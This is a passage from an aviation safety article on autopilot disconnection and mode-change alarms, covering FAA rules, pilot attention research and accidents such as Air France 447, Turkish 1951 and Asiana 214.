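| The autopilot keeps commanding a roll in one direction | Uneven ice, unbalanced fuel or unequal thrust | A sudden roll when it disconnects |
| The autopilot keeps commanding a change in pitch | A fault such as failed automatic trim | A sudden pitch change when it disconnects |
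| The aircraft exceeds the autopilot's bank or pitch limits | A situation that the pilot may have to correct | A disconnection in an unusual attitude |

The third situation matters because the first two might miss a fault like Evergreen's, where the autopilot was not countering an outside force. A check on the bank angle works whether the autopilot is causing the roll or failing to stop it.

The alert should normally be a caution or a warning, and it should give the pilots time to put their hands on the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves. The FAA prefers an autopilot to stay engaged when the aircraft is out of trim. If a manufacturer builds in an automatic disconnection for that condition, the alert has to come first, early enough for the crew to recognise the problem and act.

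Manufacturers also have to set alert thresholds that do not annoy crews, and the FAA gives no figures. Its guidance does exclude one source of false alarms by not calling for an alert when a system puts the aircraft out of trim on purpose. For example, an autopilot may trim the nose slightly up before an automatic landing. The crew should still be able to see that the function is operating.

SKYbrary's *SE032* (2022), a page in an online aviation safety library, describes a related recommendation that new aircraft give the crew an indication if the aircraft's response differs significantly from what the autopilot has been told to do. The autopilot's internal checks should also not disconnect it while it is properly correcting a deviation.

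Comair's autopilot shows why the second part is difficult. It was turning the wheel in the right direction when it disconnected. The manufacturer had set the 45-degree limit because the sensors became less accurate at extreme attitudes, and an autopilot acting on bad data could have made things worse. A higher limit might have kept the autopilot on for longer, but the autopilot was already using all of its control authority, so an earlier alert would have been more useful.

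SKYbrary lists the recommendation as completed because the FAA revised its rule and guidance, but older airliners may still lack these features.

### Should the pilot have to accept control?

In 2013, Eric Geiselman, Christopher Johnson, David Buck and Timothy Patrick proposed going further in two articles in the journal *Ergonomics in Design*. They had worked variously as pilots, crew instructors and human factors researchers. Geiselman compared a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up his hands and blurting "Your plane!" to his colleague, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013).

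When one pilot hands control to another, the second pilot acknowledges taking it. Geiselman and his colleagues wanted autopilots to follow the same procedure, warning the crew before disconnecting instead of after. AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* described this as requiring the pilot to acknowledge the handover before the autopilot gave up control.

The proposal works well for problems that develop gradually. Its two main cases were the 2009 crashes of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo and of Air France flight 447. On the Colgan flight, the speed had been falling before the stall warning and the disconnection, so an earlier alert was possible. In its guidance, the FAA already asked for much the same sequence in such cases: an alert first, then a pilot disconnecting the autopilot by hand, with the button press serving as an acknowledgement.

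Waiting for the crew's reply before disconnecting works less well when the autopilot fails or loses the data it needs, as on Air France 447. If a motor jams or a computer starts sending wrong commands, waiting would keep the faulty autopilot connected. If the pilot never replied, the system would have to either stay connected indefinitely or disconnect without consent. The industry made the same argument against the FAA's 1999 draft.

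A workable version would therefore need two procedures. For a gradual problem, the system would warn the crew and keep flying until a pilot took over. For a sudden fault, it would disconnect at once and request the acknowledgement afterwards. Pilots usually have to press a button to silence the existing alarm, which partly serves as an acknowledgement, but the press does not prove that anyone is flying.

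### Showing the margin

A display can show the crew how close they are to a threshold before they reach it and trigger an alert. *'Automation addiction,' other airline flight issues could be mitigated* (2013) reported that Geiselman and his colleagues also proposed interfaces that would make more use of the data and logic already in the aircraft's systems. They thought existing technology could do this affordably.

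An undated University of Illinois project page, *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, describes a more specific design that compares the aircraft's state with five safety envelopes. Each envelope is a boundary around a pair of flight parameters that marks where loss of control becomes likely. In passive mode, the system shows the pilot where the aircraft lies within the envelopes. The researchers planned to test the design with pilots in a simulator.

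A display like this might have shown the Comair crew their bank and speed moving towards the edge of the safe envelope before any alarm was due, provided the envelopes allowed for ice, which the aircraft's stall warning did not. The crew would still have had to look at the display. The Illinois system also has an active mode that compensates for pilot inputs that would cause a loss of control, so a pilot using it would have to know which of the two modes was on.

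## Do pilots notice the alarm and take over correctly?

When an autopilot disconnects, a pilot has to hear the alarm, recognise what it means, find out what the aircraft is doing and then make the right control inputs. Crews have failed at each of these steps. The alarm directly helps only with the first two. It sounds much the same whatever the reason for the disconnection, so pilots cannot tell from it why the autopilot stopped or what the aircraft's speed and bank are.

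### An alarm that another alarm blocked

The BEA's *Serious incident on 22 July 2011* (2012), a report by France's air accident investigators, describes an incident on an Air France Airbus A340 flying from Caracas to Paris. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when a gust took it above its maximum speed and set off the overspeed alarm, a repetitive chime. Three seconds later the co-pilot, who was not the pilot flying, pressed the disconnect button on his sidestick and pulled the stick back for six seconds. He later said he did not remember moving the stick.

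On this aircraft, deliberately disconnecting the autopilot triggers a sound called the cavalry charge, which lasts at most 1.5 seconds. The overspeed chime had priority, and by the time it first paused, the 1.5 seconds were over, so the cavalry charge never sounded.

When the autopilot disconnected, "AP OFF" appeared in amber for nine seconds and the autopilot's label disappeared from the annunciator. But the captain was turning round to put his meal tray on the seat behind him, and then dropped the handset he needed for an announcement. The co-pilot picked it up and made the announcement himself. Meanwhile the aircraft climbed at up to 5,700 feet per minute and reached 38,150 feet. When the captain noticed the altitude, he tried to correct it by selecting a descent on the autopilot panel. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, he realised that the autopilot was off.

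Airbus simulations showed that the aircraft would have gained only about 200 feet if the co-pilot had left the autopilot on. The BEA concluded that the missing sound had contributed greatly to the crew's mistake. It thought the crew would have noticed the disconnection more easily if the alarm had sounded after the chime stopped, or if they had needed to cancel it.

The A340's alarm met the standards in force when regulators certified the aircraft in 1995. On the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A380, the alarm sounds until a pilot cancels it. The BEA recommended that EASA consider requiring the same of all aeroplanes heavier than 5.7 tonnes. On any aircraft where a higher-priority alert could mask the disconnection alarm, a single tone like Garmin's would have the same weakness as the A340's.

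### Sounds that pilots do not take in

The crew of Eastern 401 apparently did not notice an altitude chime that sounded. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, the failure to notice an audible sound when one's attention is elsewhere. Pilots may also hear an alarm but ignore it because frequent false alarms have taught them to distrust the system. Or a harsh alarm may cause so much stress that they hurry to silence it before working out what it means. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* argued that distrust and stress could not fully account for the alarms that pilots missed in accidents and simulators, and that the limits of attention also played a part.

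Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, tested 28 general aviation pilots in a simulated cockpit. This and earlier simulator experiments by Dehais and his collaborators found that pilots could fail to notice critical alarms that were clearly audible. According to *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, later studies, including some in real flight, also supported the view that a demanding task leaves pilots too little mental capacity to notice an alarm.

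Brain recordings suggest that the effect begins early. In one experiment, pilots flew an approach and landing in an A320 simulator while listening to a stream of tones, 20% of which differed from the rest. When the flying was demanding, the odd tones produced a weaker early response in the brain.

The number of different alerts may also matter. *Busy and confused?* tested 60 participants on a simulated aviation task with three levels of mental load and one, two or three kinds of tone. It built on earlier evidence that high mental load and a complex mixture of sounds could each impair attention to sounds.

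These experiments are better evidence about alarms in general than about the disconnection alarm. A laboratory tone may be irrelevant to flying the aircraft, whereas pilots hear the disconnection alarm routinely and have a practised response to it. Still, the experiments show that a busy pilot can miss an audible alarm.

One remedy is to make the alarm sound harsher. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested harsh alarms on people under high mental load and found that they reduced inattentional deafness. But the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), on the loss of Air France flight 447, cited research in which operators ignored warnings that were aggressive, rare or unreliable. A rougher sound might therefore get a pilot's attention but make it harder to think about the problem.

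### One horn with two meanings

A pilot can also hear an alarm clearly and mistake it for another. This happened on 14 August 2005 aboard Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737. The cabin failed to pressurise because the pressurisation selector was in its manual position, which the crew had missed in three checklists, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned the crew that the cabin air was getting too thin.

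The 737 used the same intermittent horn on the ground to warn that the aircraft was not correctly set up for take-off. EASA (2009), summarising the Greek investigators' *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (AAIASB, 2006), said that the crew had taken the horn for a false take-off warning. The mistake was easy to persist in because a take-off warning makes no sense in the air, so a crew who heard the horn as one would naturally assume a fault.

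The pilots soon lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and into a holding pattern, where it stayed until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* said that the horn dominated the last 30 minutes of the voice recording and stopped only 44 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 10,000 feet. An alarm that continues until someone responds might have helped the A340 crew, but it could not help these pilots, who had misread the horn before they lost consciousness.

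The autopilot on flight 522 did not disconnect, so the accident is not direct evidence about the disconnection alarm, but it does show why the rule on that alarm requires it to be distinct from every other cockpit warning. Other pilots have interpreted the cabin altitude horn correctly. In July 2018, it sounded on a Boeing 737 climbing through 13,500 feet between Sydney and Melbourne. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Cabin altitude warning highlights the importance of checklist management* (2019) describes how the pilots put on their oxygen masks and the first officer found that the air conditioning switches were off. One correct response does not show that sharing a sound between warnings is safe, because the design still relies on every crew choosing the right meaning under pressure.

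### Flash Airlines 604: three seconds of autopilot

On the night of 3 January 2004, a Flash Airlines Boeing 737-300 took off from Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, and climbed over the Red Sea. Air traffic control expected it to turn left. The captain was flying by hand, and the flight recorders captured a confused attempt to engage the autopilot. The aviation website Code7700 reprints the sequence.

| Time | Event |
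|---|---|
| 02:43:55 | The captain says, "Autopilot" |
| 02:43:58 | The captain says, "Not yet" |
| 02:43:59 | The autopilot engages, and its roll mode changes to control wheel steering |
| 02:44:00 | The first officer says, "Autopilot in command sir" |
| 02:44:01 | The captain exclaims in Arabic, and the ailerons move briefly |
| 02:44:02 | The autopilot disconnects, and its alarm sounds for about two seconds |

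The autopilot had therefore engaged, but for only about three seconds. According to the *U.S. Summary Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident*, by the American team in the investigation, the captain had not been following the flight director closely when the autopilot engaged, so the system switched from heading select to control wheel steering, as designed. The captain may not have expected this or understood why it happened. Shortly afterwards he said, "see what the aircraft did?", which the Americans thought probably referred to the mode change.

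According to the American team, one of the pilots disconnected the autopilot manually. Aviation Today (2005), writing before the final report, speculated that a radio transmission might have drowned out the alarm and that a pilot had cancelled it by reflex. The captain later asked for the autopilot again, which suggests he knew it was off.

One of the pilots did not know which way the aircraft was turning. After the autopilot disconnected, the crew reselected heading select to restore the flight director's guidance. The aircraft's left bank gradually became a right bank, too slowly for the pilots to feel. The aircraft had crossed the coast, so no lights outside showed them the horizon. For 24 seconds after the right bank began, neither pilot mentioned or corrected it.

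The first officer then said, "turning right, sir". The captain replied "what?", and then "How turning right?" The bank steepened from 16 to 40 degrees during this exchange, and the captain took another 17 seconds to begin a sustained correction. Until then he had mostly turned the wheel to the right, and the aircraft reached 111 degrees of bank with its nose 46 degrees down. He had almost levelled the wings when the aircraft hit the sea.

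The first officer apparently understood the aircraft's attitude throughout and repeatedly called out "overbank", but he did not take control. He was 25 and had about 800 flying hours, while the captain was a retired air vice marshal with about 7,400. The American team thought this difference in status, and the airline's failure to train either pilot in crew cooperation, made the first officer less willing to intervene.

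#### The dispute over the cause

Egyptian authorities led the investigation, with American and French participants. The Egyptian Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Final Report of the Accident Investigation Flash Airlines flight 604* (2006) said there was "no conclusive evidence" for a probable cause, as quoted in FlightGlobal's *Egyptians highlight variety of possible technical failings*, but suggested several technical faults that might have contributed. According to FlightGlobal, the American and French investigators independently rejected those faults as causes and blamed the captain's spatial disorientation, a mistaken sense of which way is up.

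The Egyptian draft had listed three possible faults: a runaway aileron trim, a failed autopilot actuator and a jammed spoiler, a wing panel that helps the aircraft roll. The American team responded to each.

- The ailerons moved much faster than the trim motor could move them, at 0.6 degrees per second, so somebody must have been turning the wheel.
- The actuator fault would have required three simultaneous failures and did not match the recorded data. In a simulator, investigators could hold the aircraft against it with 17 to 20 pounds of force.
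- The jam would have come about 45 seconds after the aircraft started to leave its left bank, so it could not explain how the roll began.

These arguments are strong, and the last depends only on the order of events. The American team included advisers from Boeing and Honeywell, which had an interest in clearing the aircraft of blame, but the French investigators represented the passengers' home country and reached the same conclusion. Still, recorders can't capture what a pilot felt, so the best evidence for disorientation is the captain's surprise at hearing that he was turning right, followed by his inputs in the wrong direction.

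If the American account is right, the disconnection alarm may have worked correctly, but an unexpected mode change drew the captain's attention away from his instruments and the alarm could not direct it back to them.

### Air France 447, second by second

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was night, and the aircraft was in cloud at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier to rest. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying, and a more experienced co-pilot was monitoring from the left. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The BEA's final report gives the sequence in UTC.

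| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, with a light and a sound. The aircraft starts rolling right, and the pilot flying says, "I have the controls" |
| 2:10:08–10 | The flight director bars disappear and the autothrust disconnects |
| 2:10:10–13 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
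| 2:10:23 | The aircraft is climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:36 | The airspeed on the left display becomes valid again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| 2:11:37 | The monitoring pilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost immediately |
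| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The pilots evidently heard the disconnection alarm and knew what it meant. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls, and his colleague acknowledged it. The BEA called this a normal, learned reflex. It was also the kind of spoken handover Geiselman and his colleagues wanted between pilot and autopilot, but it did not help the crew understand what was wrong.

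#### The wrong first correction

The autopilot had disconnected because the measured airspeeds no longer agreed, but the alarm was much more noticeable than the speed displays. The pilots therefore knew there was a problem before they knew what it was. The messages on the aircraft's central warning screen showed the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, but none indicated that the airspeed was unreliable.

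The aircraft had also switched to "alternate law", a flight control setting that no longer stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft. The monitoring pilot read this out, but the BEA thought the pilot flying might not have understood what it meant.

A simulation showed that if the pilot flying had left the sidestick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with only slight changes in pitch and altitude. Instead, he corrected the roll with large movements, almost from stop to stop, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. At that altitude, the aircraft could not climb so steeply without losing speed. The monitoring pilot saw the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

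#### A flight director in a different mode

The flight director had been holding the cruise altitude before the disconnection. Its bars then disappeared and reappeared several times. At 2:10:26 they came back in vertical speed mode with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft had been climbing three seconds earlier. When the bars returned after 2:10:42, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the new mode.

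The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably followed the bars without realising that the mode had changed, perhaps believing they would keep him at cruise level. If so, he made a mode error while flying by hand, after an alarm had correctly signalled that the autopilot was off.

#### The stall warning

Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Other noise may have hidden it, since an alert for leaving the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning started. The pilots may also have heard the warning and disbelieved it, as crews in similar incidents often did. The BEA suggested that the pilot flying feared he was going too fast. He had reduced thrust just before the warning started, and 51 seconds into it he said, "I have the impression we have speed", and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

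The warning then became misleading. Deep in the stall, the aircraft's sensors stopped giving valid readings and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A confused crew could think that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

The BEA inferred what the pilots believed from a few short remarks and the movements of the controls, so their motives are much less certain than their recorded actions. The agency offers several explanations for the continued nose-up inputs without choosing one.

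### Startle, surprise and practice

In its report on the A340, the BEA distinguished two reactions that may explain poor takeovers. Startle is a reflex to a sudden event, such as a loud alarm, and may include an instinctive movement of the controls. Surprise occurs when the aircraft does something unexpected, and it can make a pilot forget procedures, remember events badly or react too late.

On flight 447, startle explains the abrupt first input better than the later ones. The BEA thought that the initial nose-up reaction was fairly easy to understand, but that its persistence was not. Other pilots have also pulled the nose up at first. On 12 November 2003, a TAM Airbus A330 lost its autopilot at 36,000 feet after ice blocked at least two Pitot probes. Both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed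 the nose down strongly. The load factor ranged from -0.26 g to 1.96 g over four minutes, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

The crew of flight 447 had trained for a loss of reliable airspeed, but not in the form it took. All three pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months or so, in an exercise that included no messages on the warning screen. The real event produced a stream of messages, and the crew did not connect it with the procedure they had learned. Practising a known failure teaches pilots what to do once they have identified it, but the co-pilots never identified this one.

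According to the BEA, simulator training in 2012 included little or nothing on startle and surprise. The BEA recommended that EASA introduce surprise into training scenarios. The recommendation is sensible, though the accident alone cannot show that such training would have worked. Pilots also expect trouble in a simulator, which makes real surprise difficult to reproduce.

### The takeovers that ended safely

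Accident reports overstate how often takeovers fail, because a crew who disconnect the autopilot and land normally have nothing to report. Small mistakes are undercounted, since a crew who miss the alarm for a few seconds may never report it or may not know they missed it. Evidence can also be lost after an incident. In one A340 incident, the voice recorder kept only the last two hours and the flight continued for about eight, so the recording of the event was gone by the time the aircraft landed.

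In its investigation of flight 447, the BEA studied how other crews had responded in 13 cases where Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected by itself every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. The aircraft kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, except in deliberate descents, the largest of which was 3,500 feet. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA knew of about 40 other cases for which it had incomplete data.

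None of the 13 crews appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem. The crews managed by holding a cruise attitude or descending, and by re-engaging the autopilot when they could. So a crew could take over safely without knowing why the autopilot had disconnected, if it kept the aircraft steady.

Comparing the two Air France flights gives the clearest evidence of what the alarm achieves. On flight 447, the alarm sounded and a pilot took the controls almost at once. On the A340, it did not sound, and the captain did not know for about a minute and a half that he had to fly. The A340 crew also had an overspeed alarm to deal with, and one of them had pressed the button himself, so this is not a controlled comparison. It still supports the claim that the alarm prompts a pilot to take control, but the events on flight 447 after 2:10:05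 give no reason to expect the alarm to do more than that.

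## Why is there no such alarm when the autopilot changes mode?

An autopilot usually stays engaged when it changes mode, so the change does not trigger the disconnection alarm. That alarm means a pilot should take the controls, whereas a mode change has no standard response. In most cases the crew chose the new mode or armed it minutes earlier, and they should let the automation continue.

A silent mode change can still be dangerous. Two airliners crashed, one in 2009 and one in 2013, after slowing too much on the approach to landing, although their autothrottles were on. Each autothrottle had entered a mode in which it did not control the aircraft's speed, and the annunciator marked the change with a single word.

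### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot engaged. The captain was supervising him as his instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The left radio altimeter, one of two instruments that measure height above the ground, was showing -8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

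The altimeter system treated this reading as valid and gave no fault warning. The crew had some hint of a problem, because a horn that warns of landing with the wheels up had sounded several times during the descent, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". But the right autopilot had its own working altimeter, and neither the pilots' manuals nor their training explained that the autothrottle took its height from the left one, whichever autopilot was flying.

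Air traffic control turned the aircraft towards the runway closer in than usual, which left it above the glide slope, so the crew selected vertical speed mode to descend to it. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), a study for the Dutch investigation, explains why this exposed the fault. The autothrottle has a landing mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles just before touchdown. It becomes active when the measured height is very low, the flaps are well extended and the aircraft is not in altitude hold. The false height and the flaps already met the first two conditions. Selecting vertical speed ended altitude hold, and a second later the autothrottle began pulling the levers back to idle.

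The table gives local times, combining the two reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:22:59 | The crew try to engage the left autopilot as well. The right one disconnects and its alarm sounds until they re-engage it three seconds later |
| 10:24:13 | The crew select vertical speed mode at 2,000 feet |
| 10:24:14 | The autothrottle annunciation changes from "MCP SPD" to "RETARD" |
| 10:24:46 | The aircraft captures the glide slope at about 1,300 feet |
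| 10:25:23 | The speed falls below the selected 144 knots, at about 750 feet |
| About 10:25:38 | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | The stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall, starts at about 460 feet and 107 knots |
| 10:25:50 | A pilot disconnects the autothrottle, with the levers at idle |
| 10:25:56 | The crew push the levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits a field short of the runway |

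With the engines idling, the autopilot had to raise the nose to stay on the glide slope, which slowed the plane further. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

The disconnection alarm worked as intended a little over a minute before the autothrottle changed mode. The crew heard it and put the autopilot back on within seconds. The alarm did not sound for the mode change because the autopilot and the autothrottle were both still engaged.

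#### One label for two modes

"RETARD" was accurate, but two of the 737's autothrottle modes had that label. In the ordinary one, the autothrottle closes the throttles for a descent, then normally switches to "ARM", in which it can still protect the aircraft against low speed. In the landing mode, it doesn't hold a speed or protect against a low one, and it pulls the levers back if a pilot pushes them forward. During an automatic landing, "FLARE" also appears, for the autopilot's part of the manoeuvre. It never appeared here because the autopilot was using the correct height.

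The crew wanted idle thrust at that moment because they had to descend and slow down at the same time. For about 75 seconds, the aircraft did what they expected. After that, the signs of trouble were that the levers had not moved forward again and "RETARD" had not gone away. Dekker argued that people are very poor at noticing when something doesn't happen, especially when the system has so far behaved as they expected.

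The Dutch Safety Board largely agreed about those 75 seconds, but found it unclear why nobody noticed the falling speed in the 25 seconds that followed. The pilots were working through the landing checklist, and the observer was telling the cabin crew to sit down. Under the airline's rules, the captain should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because the aircraft was not yet ready to land.

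The same fault had occurred on two flights of the same aircraft in the two days before the accident, and both crews turned off the autothrottle and continued safely. BCA's *The Human Engine Interface* (2020), a trade magazine article, says that both crews had noticed the "RETARD" annunciation. The Dutch investigators also learned of four similar events after the accident, all of which ended in safe landings. Those four aircraft were already on the glide slope in a stable approach, where idle thrust would soon have looked wrong. This suggests that the annunciation helped most when the aircraft's behaviour also seemed odd.

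A sound for every mode change would probably not have helped the crew of flight 1951 much. It would have played when they selected vertical speed, and again a second later when the autothrottle changed. They would have had to notice the extra sound, look at the annunciator and know that "RETARD" should not have been showing. Dekker doubted that a first officer on his seventeenth flight in a 737 would have had that knowledge ready.

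#### Whose job was it to catch the fault?

According to BCA, Boeing knew that a faulty radio altimeter could make the autothrottle close the throttles in flight, but reasoned that the cockpit gave crews enough warning. In 2004 the company added a note to a guide for crews and mechanics preparing an aircraft for departure, telling them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was out of service. The altimeter on flight 1951 was not known to be faulty before take-off, so the crew had no reason to consult the guide.

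After the accident, Boeing advised crews to monitor the aircraft more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker objected that this left in place a design in which one failed sensor could remove speed control. His objection is convincing because the advice relied on pilots spotting something that a properly trained crew had just missed. The success of earlier crews shows that monitoring had some value, but there is still a case for fixing the design.

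### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilots' own actions had put the autothrottle in a mode that did not control airspeed, and no sensor had failed.

The crew were making a visual approach and needed to lose height. The pilot flying selected flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that this altitude was 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to a mode labelled "HOLD", in which it stays on but leaves the levers where the pilot put them.

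The NTSB described the rest of the approach in these steps:

1. The pilot flying called for the flight directors to be off, but the crew never had both off at the same time.
2. The aircraft descended through the normal three-degree path at about 500 feet, sinking at 1,200 feet per minute with the throttles at idle.
3. Nobody made the callout due at 500 feet.
4. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the pilot monitoring called "speed" and added go-around thrust.
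5. The pilots pulled the control column fully back, and the stick shaker activated.

With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors together would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. Some Asiana crews switched them off and on again for this purpose when circling to land, but not on visual approaches. Boeing's manuals did not mention the practice, and Boeing had not described the effect to the crew of flight 214. One of their flight directors was still on, and switching it off would have restored automatic speed control.

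AIN reported that the pilot monitoring probably missed the change to "HOLD" because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further. As at Amsterdam, the speed was supposed to be falling when the autothrottle stopped controlling it. "HOLD" is also a poor label, because a pilot glancing at it could think the autothrottle was holding the speed.

A sound for mode changes might also have gone unheard here, because the pilot disconnected the autopilot at about the time the autothrottle changed mode. The disconnection alarm could have covered the mode-change sound, much as the overspeed chime covered the disconnection alarm on the Air France A340. The autothrottle was still on, so no separate caution for autothrust disconnection was due.

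The NTSB named the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" as one part of the probable cause, along with poor monitoring of the speed and a late go-around. It listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors. It also asked the FAA to require better training on the 777's autothrottle modes, including the logic by which the autothrottle activates itself. Automatic activation could restore thrust at low speed and might have saved the aircraft, but it did not work in "HOLD".

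Pilots had lost track of speed control in a similar way long before. Rosenkrans quoted the NTSB's report on a DC-10 that stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. The captain may have pulled a speed knob while setting it, which would have changed the autothrust's mode and in turn switched the autopilot from holding a speed to holding a rate of climb. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain the climb until the aircraft stalled.

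### Korean Air Lines 007

A sound for mode changes also cannot help when an expected change never happens. In 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 flew a constant heading for about five and a half hours after leaving Anchorage, instead of following its programmed route. The Boeing 747 strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

Investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, did not rule out either of Riley's explanations: the crew never selected the inertial navigation mode, or they selected it more than 7.5 nautical miles from the route and the mode stayed armed.

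Radar measurements limit when the crew could have made the second mistake. The aircraft was about 6 miles off its route 27 minutes after take-off, and about 12 miles off after 49 minutes. If the crew had selected the navigation mode early enough, the autopilot should have captured the route. Riley's suggestion that the aircraft never came close enough to the route can therefore be right only if they selected that mode later.

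In that case, a pilot checking the selector switch would have seen it pointing to inertial navigation, the mode the crew had selected, while the autopilot was still holding a heading.

### What the rules require instead of an alarm

Under section 25.1329(i) of the eCFR, "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication." The section also requires manufacturers to design the controls and indications to minimise crew errors and confusion, and to make the indications visible to each pilot in any expected lighting.

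The FAA recommends that annunciations tell pilots what the system is doing, what it will do next and what targets it is using. Active and armed modes should appear in different places and colours. When an armed mode becomes active, an extra cue should draw attention to it, such as a box and flashing for about ten seconds. Internal steps that make no difference to the pilots, such as the move from capturing a landing beam to tracking it, do not need an annunciation.

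Sound is the exception. The FAA wants aural notification of mode changes "limited to special considerations". Two cases in the guidance involve or may involve sound:

- When the system is protecting the aircraft from low speed for a sustained period, the crew should get both an aural and a visual alert.
- When the autopilot drops out of approach mode but stays engaged in another mode, the crew should get an aural warning, a visual alert or both.

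The second case covers the reversion that Riley described, in which the autopilot loses the landing beam and keeps descending.

The agency admits that experience in service has shown mode annunciation alone "may be insufficient", because it can be "unclear or not compelling enough", especially when the crew are busy. Its guidance therefore says manufacturers should consider what would happen if a crew missed each mode change and add an alert where necessary, but largely leaves them to decide when one is needed.

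There is good evidence that pilots can miss mode changes even when the displays show them. Rosenkrans described a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The displays showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended path. He also quoted Boeing researchers who found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of the mode changes highlighted on the main display.

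Boeing designed the 737-800 and the 777 before the current rule took effect in 2006. A new design with one label for two autothrottle modes would be hard to reconcile with the FAA's demand for unambiguous annunciations. Paragraph (m) of the rule also prohibits the autothrust from creating a hazard when a pilot overrides it using the thrust levers. On flight 1951, the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle just after a pilot had pushed them forward to recover.

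### What would a sound for every change cost?

The number of mode changes varies with the aircraft, the route and air traffic control. A flight that levels off twice during the climb and twice during the descent has roughly 20 mode changes from the level-offs alone. Each level-off involves altitude capture, altitude hold and a change of autothrust mode, and resuming the climb or descent usually needs a new vertical mode and a new autothrust mode, for a total of five changes.

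| Part of the flight | Estimated changes |
|---|---|
| Leaving the take-off modes | 3 |
| Two level-offs during the climb | 10 |
| Levelling off at cruise | 3 |
| Starting the descent | 2 |
| Two level-offs during the descent | 10 |
| Turning onto the approach and following the beams | 3 |
| Total | 31 |

During the recorded approach of flight 1951, the crew's selections and the automation together produced at least eight mode changes between 10:19:19 and 10:24:46. These were level change, altitude hold, localizer capture, vertical speed, glide slope capture and three changes of autothrottle mode. An alarm for every mode change would have sounded about every 40 seconds on average.

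If an alarm sounded at every mode change, a crew would hear it 31 times per flight. Even if crews dangerously misunderstood a change once in every 50 flights, which is surely too pessimistic, they would hear 1,550 alarms for each one that mattered. At the Air Inter 148 investigators' rate of one unnoticed mode error per 100,000 flying hours, crews on two-hour flights would hear 1.55 million alarms per error. The real figure is probably between the two, because crews leave many of their errors unreported.

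The disconnection alarm may sound only once on a routine flight, when a pilot takes over to land, and the crew have to do the same thing every time it sounds. If Boeing's figures apply to all 31 mode changes, pilots miss between 9 and 12 of them on an ordinary flight, almost always without harm. An alarm for every mode change would mostly alert pilots to changes they could safely have missed.

The extra sounds would also make other alarms less effective. Pilots might learn to ignore alarms, or the extra sounds might mask something more important. On flight 1951, the landing gear horn had already sounded on and off for minutes, and the crew could not fully work out why.

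This is a reason not to give every mode change a sound. A few well-chosen changes could still have one, but they are hard to choose in advance.

### Sounds for selected changes

Airbus aircraft sound a triple click for some mode reversions and for a loss of automatic landing capability. These events are rare and the crew have not asked for them, so the click is far more likely to be informative than a sound for every mode change would be.

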